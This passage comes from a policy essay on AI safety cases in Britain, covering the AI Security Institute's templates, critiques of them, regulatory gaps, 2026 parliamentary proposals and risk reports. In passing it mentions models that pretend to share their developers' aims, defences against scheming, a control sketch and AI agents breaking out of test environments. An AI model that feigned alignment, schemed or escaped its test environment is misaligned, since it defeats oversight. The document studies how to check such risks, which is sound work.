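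This is a fair description of the cyber template, which begins with a finished model. If that model is too weak to help an attacker, how the developer trained it doesn't affect the argument. The best reply is that developers don't choose a model's abilities one by one, the way engineers choose the strength of a wing, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do, and a record of careful decisions can't replace those tests.

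But the reply doesn't help a developer whose safety case reveals a problem, such as a model that is good at hacking. By then the developer has paid for the training and has a strong reason to reinterpret the results. If it had started the case earlier, it could have decided in advance what result would be unacceptable, or changed the training data when that was less expensive.

The criticism that the literature concentrates on deployment fits the debate sketch less well. Two of the sketch's four main claims are about what training achieves, and a third relies on further training while the agent is in use. The York researchers list the sketch among the documents they surveyed but don't cite it when they make this criticism. Even the template covers the period after release, through its monitoring and revision procedures.

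*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also objects to the February 2025 paper's idea of a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Decisions at one stage affect the others, so separate documents could miss how the stages interact. One possible compromise is to follow the offshore rules. Regulators check an installation at several stages, but the operator keeps revising one safety case, and HSE treats even dismantling as a stage in developing that document. An AI company could similarly revise a single case and have it reviewed before training, before internal use and before release.

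Offshore practice supports the York criticism in another respect. Barrell called the company's system for managing safety the heart of the case. HSE considers a case unlikely to be adequate unless it covers topics such as accountability, safety culture, staff training and working hours. A completed cyber template would fail this standard. The institute never presented the template as a full case, which is a good answer to the charge that it misunderstood safety cases. However, it has published no template for the rest of a full case.

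The York researchers' criticism of how the template is constructed is narrower. They object that its claim about novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. But the lowest goals in their own example also rest directly on evidence, so this can't always be a fault. The problem is that the template's claim is too broad for its evidence. Barrett and colleagues fix this by narrowing the claim and stating the steps of the argument.

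The example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* covers the danger of models that only pretend to share their developers' aims and the danger of models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for each danger has separate branches for development, deployment and the period after deployment, which shows how a safety case might cover a system's whole life. But its evidence consists of references to existing research rather than results from a particular model, so the example is no closer to a finished safety case than the sketches the paper criticises.

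### Whether arguing for safety biases the writer

Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may look harder for evidence of safety than for hazards. Haddon-Cave found this in military safety cases, which he called self-fulfilling prophecies because their authors argued that equipment was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes the same objection to safety cases in general, and thinks engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe.

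Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which worked with the institute on the control sketch, applies the objection to researchers who write safety cases for AI. He also worries about tests that would support a safety case if the model passed but wouldn't change anyone's plans if it failed. He would prefer companies to publish risk reports that set out the evidence they have, whatever it suggests.

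Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote the control sketch, says that working on safety cases improved his understanding of the risks, for example by making him think about failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. His experience is compatible with Greenblatt's worry, because Clymer was studying what a convincing argument would require and had no particular model to defend, whereas a company's staff might be writing about a product their employer had already decided to release.

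The York researchers reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. The reply describes good practice correctly, but it is weaker as a defence of safety cases. It counts every biased case as a bad one and doesn't show how often people manage to write good ones, and the Nimrod safety case was also supposed to follow good practice.

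To reduce the bias, McDermid and Kelly suggested that authors argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and point out where more work is needed. The cyber template is close to this, since its main claim is about acceptable risk and it lists eight ways its argument could be wrong. Kelly also thought a safety case needed someone skilled at challenging it, as well as someone skilled at writing it. But having an independent adviser doesn't guarantee that a safety case will cover every serious hazard. Nimrod had one, and its safety case still failed to deal with fuel lines beside pipes at 400 degrees.

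The institute has less reason than a company to want a reassuring answer, because it has no model to sell. This protection seems limited, since the Ministry of Defence wasn't selling the Nimrod aircraft either, and its project team still helped to produce a safety case based on the assumption that it was safe. But the ministry needed the Nimrod to keep flying, and the institute doesn't depend on any particular model in the same way. Its staff are more likely to be biased towards a method they helped to invent, such as debate, than towards a company's product.

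A company that uses the institute's template does not gain whatever protection the institute has. The institute wrote the claims, but the company would choose the test exercises, set the pass marks and decide when it had answered each objection. Commercial pressure is most likely to affect those choices. The company's staff would also have to work out for themselves why the template includes each step, or they would miss the understanding that Cullen and Barrell hoped operators would gain from writing their own cases.

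A public body that writes a template may also find it harder to review safety cases built from it. UK offshore regulations require operators to have independent people check critical equipment, and people don't count as independent if they have been responsible for what they would be checking. The rule doesn't cover regulators or AI, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a company built a safety case from the institute's template, the institute could sensibly check the company's test results and leave the reasoning taken from the template to someone else.

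## From voluntary template to legal requirement in Britain

As of December 2026, no British law requires an AI company to write a safety case, and no official has the job of accepting or rejecting one. If Parliament created that job, the institute's templates would supply only a small part of what the officials needed.

### What a regulator would need

In their general 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues identified four things that regulators need before they can rely on safety cases, and Britain has part of each. The first is a body that can receive the documents securely, because a good safety case contains trade secrets and details of a model's weaknesses. The others are reviewers with enough expertise and time, an agreed standard for an adequate case, and outside organisations to help.

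| Need | What Britain has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A secure recipient | An institute that already tests unreleased models | A legal duty on companies to send it anything |
| Expert reviewers | More than 100 technical specialists | Power to demand information or access |
| A standard of adequacy | Early work on technical best practice | A definition of acceptable risk |
| Third parties | An assurance industry, and a few reviews of companies' cases | Official certification of reviewers |

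The institute is the obvious recipient of safety cases. Buhl and colleagues suggested that governments sign agreements with companies and set up a secure platform for voluntary submissions, which would need no new law. But voluntary agreements last only as long as the companies are willing and able to keep them. A company that released a model during a loss of access like the 17-day one in September could send its safety case afterwards, too late to affect the release decision.

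Expertise is Britain's strongest point. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than private companies. But reviewing safety cases takes a lot of work. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's inability case, which covered one danger. At that rate, a regulator that received 20 safety cases a year, each covering five dangers, would need about 33 full-time reviewers. That is equivalent to up to a third of the institute's technical specialists, who are already responsible for testing models.

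The reviewers would also need information they can't get from tests, such as who in the company has the authority to withdraw a model. Buhl and colleagues therefore say an ideal review body would have information-gathering powers. The cyber template leaves out evidence that tests can't supply, so a regulator would have to write that part of the requirements from scratch.

Speed is another difficulty. An offshore operator submits its safety case at least six months before a platform starts work, whereas DeepMind expected its case to hold for only about four months. If a regulator copied the offshore timetable, a safety case could expire before the regulator had accepted it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a guide to the use of AI in building AI published on 30 November, automated research could outpace people's ability to assess risks and develop safeguards. A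 regulator could save time by reading drafts while a company was still developing the model, as nuclear regulators do with plant designs, but it would then need staff to follow each company continuously.

The lack of a standard is harder to fix by hiring. Buhl and colleagues thought regulators might want to wait until regulators could tell developers what they expected, but also that writing and reviewing early cases would be the way to find out. They argued that regulators don't have to wait for better safety methods for very capable models before asking for safety cases, because a company shouldn't release a dangerous model if nobody can write an adequate case for it.

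This reasoning is sound, but it makes a legal requirement far more restrictive than it looks. For some models, a duty to submit an adequate case might amount to a ban until researchers made a breakthrough. Ministers would have to be willing to defend that ban, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a lower standard.

Outside organisations are the least urgent need. Buhl and colleagues don't consider them essential at the start, but they suggest that an auditor could supply evidence for a safety case, a specialist could repeat one of its tests, and a third party could write an opposing "risk case" to counter the developer's bias. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that British AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems, has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Most people in these jobs probably don't work on catastrophic risks from frontier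 models, so the figures are a poor guide to how many could review a safety case.

### What ministers and Parliament proposed in 2026

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), found in October that the government had not introduced it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by then either.

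Pressure grew after AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) included pre-market testing by regulators in its discussion of problems with existing protections. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain.

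The government replied with smaller measures. In a written statement on 12 October, Narayan announced plans for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents and said ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. One possible change was a way to identify and report near misses. Narayan also promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify companies' claims about their systems. He warned that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks, but did not mention safety cases.

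In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London the same day, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and gave the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards. The speech opened with the history of the factory inspectorate. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills, but the laws achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 the government appointed the first four inspectors, who had thousands of mills to cover. A legal duty to produce safety cases could fail in the same way, because companies could satisfy it with worthless documents if nobody competent read them.

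The most detailed proposals came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November. Its summary does not use the term "safety case", but several of the ten gaps it identifies are things that a regulator would need in order to use one:

- a definition of acceptable harms and risks
- legal powers to obtain access to models
- independent verification of companies' safety claims
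- evidence of safety before release
- power to restrict or stop the use of a model

The committee also proposes a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Safety cases would be useful under such a general duty because it wouldn't specify which tests to run, so an inspector couldn't simply check that they had been done. Someone would have to judge whether a company had done enough, and the company is best placed to explain why it thinks it has.

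The committee says the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide how much risk is acceptable. That would supply the limit missing from the cyber template. The institute would also no longer have to make a political judgement for which it has no mandate.

A British law would have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. An oil platform in British waters can't move to avoid inspection, but an AI company could withhold a model from British customers or release it for anyone to download. Britain could probably make a safety case a condition of selling a model in the country. It would be much harder to require one for training or internal use, which the two sketches cover. This is one reason the committee is interested in an international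 convention, and it is collecting evidence on the idea before Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

At the end of November, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham with its assessment in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read two passages to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In one passage, the directors wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain about this. Neither passage mentions safety cases. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

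If that is right, a company can't honestly complete an argument like the debate sketch for those systems today. The institute had reached a similar view in 2025, but now its directors were telling the prime minister about it.

Burnham answered with four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. For independent verification, he suggested that outside experts might work inside the companies. These experts could check whether staff followed the procedures described in a safety case, which a reader outside the company can't do. But Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation, not as a bill, and didn't say who would employ the experts or what they could do if they found a problem.

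### What companies have promised

Companies' safety frameworks have changed since 2024, so quotations from early versions can mislead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, relies on regular risk reports instead.

Google DeepMind has stayed closer to the original idea. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, and before large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group instead considers separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases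 about training runs suggest that it has since become more interested in the method.

These promises have produced useful documents, including the DeepMind case and Anthropic's sabotage reports. But they are weak substitutes for a legal duty, because each company decides when its threshold has been reached, judges its own argument and can rewrite the policy later. Buhl and colleagues had asked for a firmer commitment not to deploy future generations of models until a safety case had passed internal review. They also wanted companies to share their safety cases with governments.

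### One body with three jobs

The institute already drafts example safety case arguments and tests AI models. If it also advised a regulator on what counts as an adequate safety case, it would influence these arguments at every stage.

There are good reasons to combine the jobs. Few people in government understand frontier models, and a second body would have to compete with the institute for them. Testers who have watched a model solve exercises in unexpected ways are also well placed to recognise a naive claim about its limits. The institute already has relationships with the companies, which a new body would take years to build. The people who wrote the cyber template also know best which of its assumptions are unsupported.

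Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute extend this work by helping to set the requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify the firms that meet them. They acknowledge that supporting the assurance industry would go beyond the institute's current remit and need a deliberate political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

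The main objection is that the institute would be assessing its own template. Suppose the template wrongly assumes that a model that fails at easy attacks will also fail at hard ones. The institute follows the template and tests the model on easy attacks, the model fails, and the institute advises the regulator that an argument in this form is adequate. The template, the test and the advice all depend on the same assumption, so they are not separate checks. If three independent bodies each had an even chance of noticing the mistake, all three would miss it one time in eight, whereas one team doing all three jobs with the same blind spot would miss it half the time.

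Shared software could have a similar effect. The institute's testing framework, Inspect, is free to use, and several national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope it will become the industry standard. This would lower costs and make results easier to compare, but a fault in the software could then give a company and its reviewer the same wrong answer.

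The institute's reliance on company goodwill might also lead it to soften its criticism, even if nobody made a threat. If it advised a regulator that a company's argument had failed, the company could respond by sharing its next model later or on worse terms. Buhl and colleagues list regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees, as a possible drawback of safety cases. Reviewing safety cases takes subjective judgement, which leaves room for favours, and officials may come to depend on companies for knowledge of safety methods.

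In the September letter, Onwurah objected to the chair of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, keeping that post while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict of interest too significant to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. The letter does not concern the institute, but ministers would face the same question about an adviser that accepts a company's support for its research grants and then assesses the company's arguments.

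A separate regulator would solve only the first problem. Its staff could judge the institute's template as critically as anyone else's, but without a legal right to see models, they would depend on the companies as much as the institute does now. Legal access would reduce that dependence whichever body did the reviewing. A government that could pass only one of these reforms should probably start with access, because it would also make the existing tests more secure.

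If ministers kept the jobs together, they could still reduce the conflict. One team could write templates and another could advise on standards, and an outside group could review any argument built on the institute's own template. Buhl and colleagues recommend that governments consider an appeals process or regular audits of the review body. They also suggest publishing guidance on how it reaches decisions, so that outsiders can judge whether it treats companies consistently. These measures would cost little compared with building a second institute, although the outside reviewers would come from the same small pool of experts.

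### Risk reports instead

Some of the people who helped develop AI safety cases now prefer a less demanding document, the risk report. In it, a company describes the dangers it has found and the evidence for and against each one, but doesn't have to conclude that the model is safe enough. Joshua Clymer, a co-author of the control sketch, thinks risk reports are the better approach for now because they take less work and hinder AI development less. Clymer therefore expects them to be more politically feasible, and thinks policy should focus on transparency in the near term.

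Clymer also thinks the name "safety case" is a disadvantage in the United States, where people associate it with slow nuclear licensing and European regulation. This matters less in Britain, which has used safety cases for decades. But most of the companies a British law would affect are American, and the White House has shown it can interrupt their cooperation with the institute.

Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection. If very powerful systems arrive within about four years, he expects companies to be unable to write convincing safety cases for them, mainly because their security and defences against scheming won't be good enough. He also doubts that a company would voluntarily slow down because it lacked a safety case. If companies can't meet a requirement and won't obey it, the requirement could lead to dishonest arguments, whereas people could at least learn from a risk report what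 the company knew. Buck Shlegeris, the control sketch's other outside author, similarly thinks researchers give safety cases too much attention, because the political will they depend on is so unlikely.

The institute's letter strengthens this argument. If nobody can reliably show that safety methods will work for more powerful systems, a company that has to submit a safety case must either exaggerate or stop, while a company writing a risk report can admit that it doesn't know whether its methods will work.

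However, a risk report does not itself require any action, so a company could report a serious danger, release the model the same day and still comply with its duty. Greenblatt's worry about tests that change nobody's plans applies equally to a report that nobody has the power to act on. The committee's proposed power to stop deployment would therefore matter at least as much under a system of risk reports.

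Reports also depend on what companies are willing to disclose. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Redactions can be justified on security grounds, and METR found an earlier set justified on balance. A regulator with secure storage could read the full version, so risk reports also need a trusted recipient.

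Britain could start by requiring either safety cases or risk reports and end up with much the same system. Buhl and colleagues describe a first stage in which the law requires companies to submit safety cases but gives the regulator no power to penalise them or block a release. The regulator would learn how to review the documents, perhaps through a provisional body that only gave advice, and Parliament could add powers later if the evidence of danger justified them. At that first stage, the practical difference is that a company must end a safety case by arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas in a risk report it can leave that judgement to the reader. A reader who finds the argument in a safety case unconvincing therefore has a reason to object to the release.

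Much of the work on a safety case would carry over to a risk report. A company reporting that its model is bad at hacking still has to explain whether the exercises resembled real attacks and whether the testers tried hard enough. The cyber template already breaks those questions down, and officials could use that part as a checklist for risk reports without accepting the template's conclusion or its three unsupported assumptions.
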